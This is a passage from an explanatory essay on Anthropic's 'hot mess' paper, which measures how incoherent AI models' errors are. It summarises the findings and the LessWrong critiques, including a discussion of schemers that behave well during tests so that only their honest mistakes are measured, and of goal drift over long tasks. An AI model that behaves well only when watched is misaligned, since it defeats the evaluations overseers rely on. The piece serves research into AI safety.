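Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is the fraction of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 if the errors cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, the researchers used unit tests, which automatically check whether code works. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The table applies these formulas to four invented models on a task with ten tests.

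| Model's behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same five tests every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fails the same one test every time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The first two models fail equally often, but only the first fails consistently. The second and fourth show that when a model is equally likely to pass every test, its incoherence equals its pass rate. A model that improves from a 50% pass rate to 90% therefore becomes more incoherent by this measure, even though it makes a fifth as many errors.

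Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, all from 2025. Their clearest result was that errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

More mistakes don't automatically mean that a larger share of the error is random. In the table's simplest case, a lower pass rate means lower incoherence. The finding therefore doesn't follow just from longer tasks being harder and producing more mistakes, as one reader thought it did. The researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

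*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison. A long argument can support any of the possible answers to a question, while a short one may be able to support only one or two. Longer attempts would then disagree more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it. The correlation would remain, but it would be less clear that long reasoning causes a model to lose track of its goal.

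The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a hand-written program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This bears fairly directly on Ruthenis's claim, since the training target was an optimiser. However, the largest transformer had only 5 million parameters, and every training example had the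 same goal.

The paper also includes an earlier survey by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Some people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only 15 people took part, and *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* found the arguments built on the survey reasonable but too weak to support their conclusions.

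### What the errors can reveal

The strongest criticism came in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong writer RobertM. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is random, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it hardly ever fails. Its incoherence would not reassure him about what it might do. Someone else pointed out that the best strategy sometimes involves chance. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses differently from game to game, and would count as incoherent under a measure that treats all variation as noise.

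A co-author replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that the paper had studied something closer to the consistency of errors across attempts. The summary by Hägele and colleagues now uses "error incoherence" throughout and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein defended the main conclusion. He said he would much rather face a model whose errors were mostly random, because if it ever pursued a wrong goal, other copies of it probably wouldn't be pursuing the same one. He also argued that companies train models to make fewer errors, without particularly pushing the remaining errors to be random or systematic.

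They also disagreed about schemers. Sohl-Dickstein counted a schemer as a clear case of bias, since it consistently achieves an outcome that nobody wanted. RobertM answered that a schemer would behave well during the tests, so the only errors left to measure would be its honest mistakes, which could be as random as any other model's. RobertM seems to be right, because the method can only split up errors that researchers observe.

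Consistent errors are weak evidence of a goal. The Pong player with reversed controls presses the wrong button every time, so its errors have no variance, yet it isn't predicting anything. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin also failed consistently, perhaps out of habit. Low incoherence could therefore mean a wrong goal or a bad habit. High incoherence is more informative because it is evidence that the system doesn't notice and correct itself when it strays from a goal.

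Random errors can also have several sources. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Some of these failures may be easy to fix. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so averaging 32 attempts removed about 97% of it. Averaging can't correct an email that an agent has already sent, but the agent could compare several drafts before sending one.

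### One goal or many projects

A direct test of whether one goal governs a system would need many unrelated tasks in which the suspected goal and the instructions called for different actions. The o3 experiment with invented documents comes closer to this than any of the measures above. But it mostly used short programming tasks, so it doesn't show what the model would do over a week of varied work.

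Models may also fail to keep the same goal over a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) argues that an agent's context, the text it accumulates while working, can undermine the goal it started with. The paper cites Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of running a vending-machine business, in which even capable language models sometimes failed catastrophically over long runs.

A commenter under RobertM's critique questioned whether a system should come to have a single goal as it becomes more capable. Google is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is probably less coherent, because its parts now work towards many different things. People also take up new projects as they learn, and those projects needn't serve a larger purpose. The commenter suggested distinguishing *relative coherence*, how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could,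 from *absolute coherence*, how much the system can bring together for one task. Google has probably lost relative coherence while gaining absolute coherence as it grew.

Another commenter replied that AI companies are deliberately training for the second kind. To solve a new problem, a system has to connect many steps it already knows, and it can't do this if it keeps losing track of what it is doing. This is a good reason to expect models to stay on one task for longer, but a weaker reason to expect all their tasks to serve the same goal, which Ruthenis's account requires and which would contradict shard theory.

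Agency can also be divided between systems. A user may supply the goal, a language model may make the plan, and an ordinary program may store the memory and carry out the actions. Together they can pursue an outcome persistently even if the model itself has no lasting goal, and measuring the model alone would not detect this.

A system whose parts sometimes work against each other may still be dangerous. If it is much more intelligent than a rival with perfectly consistent goals, it could still win. It could also spend effort on making itself more consistent, though a system with modest projects may do better to work on those instead. A system has more reason to resolve its internal conflicts first if it wants as much as possible of something over a very long time.
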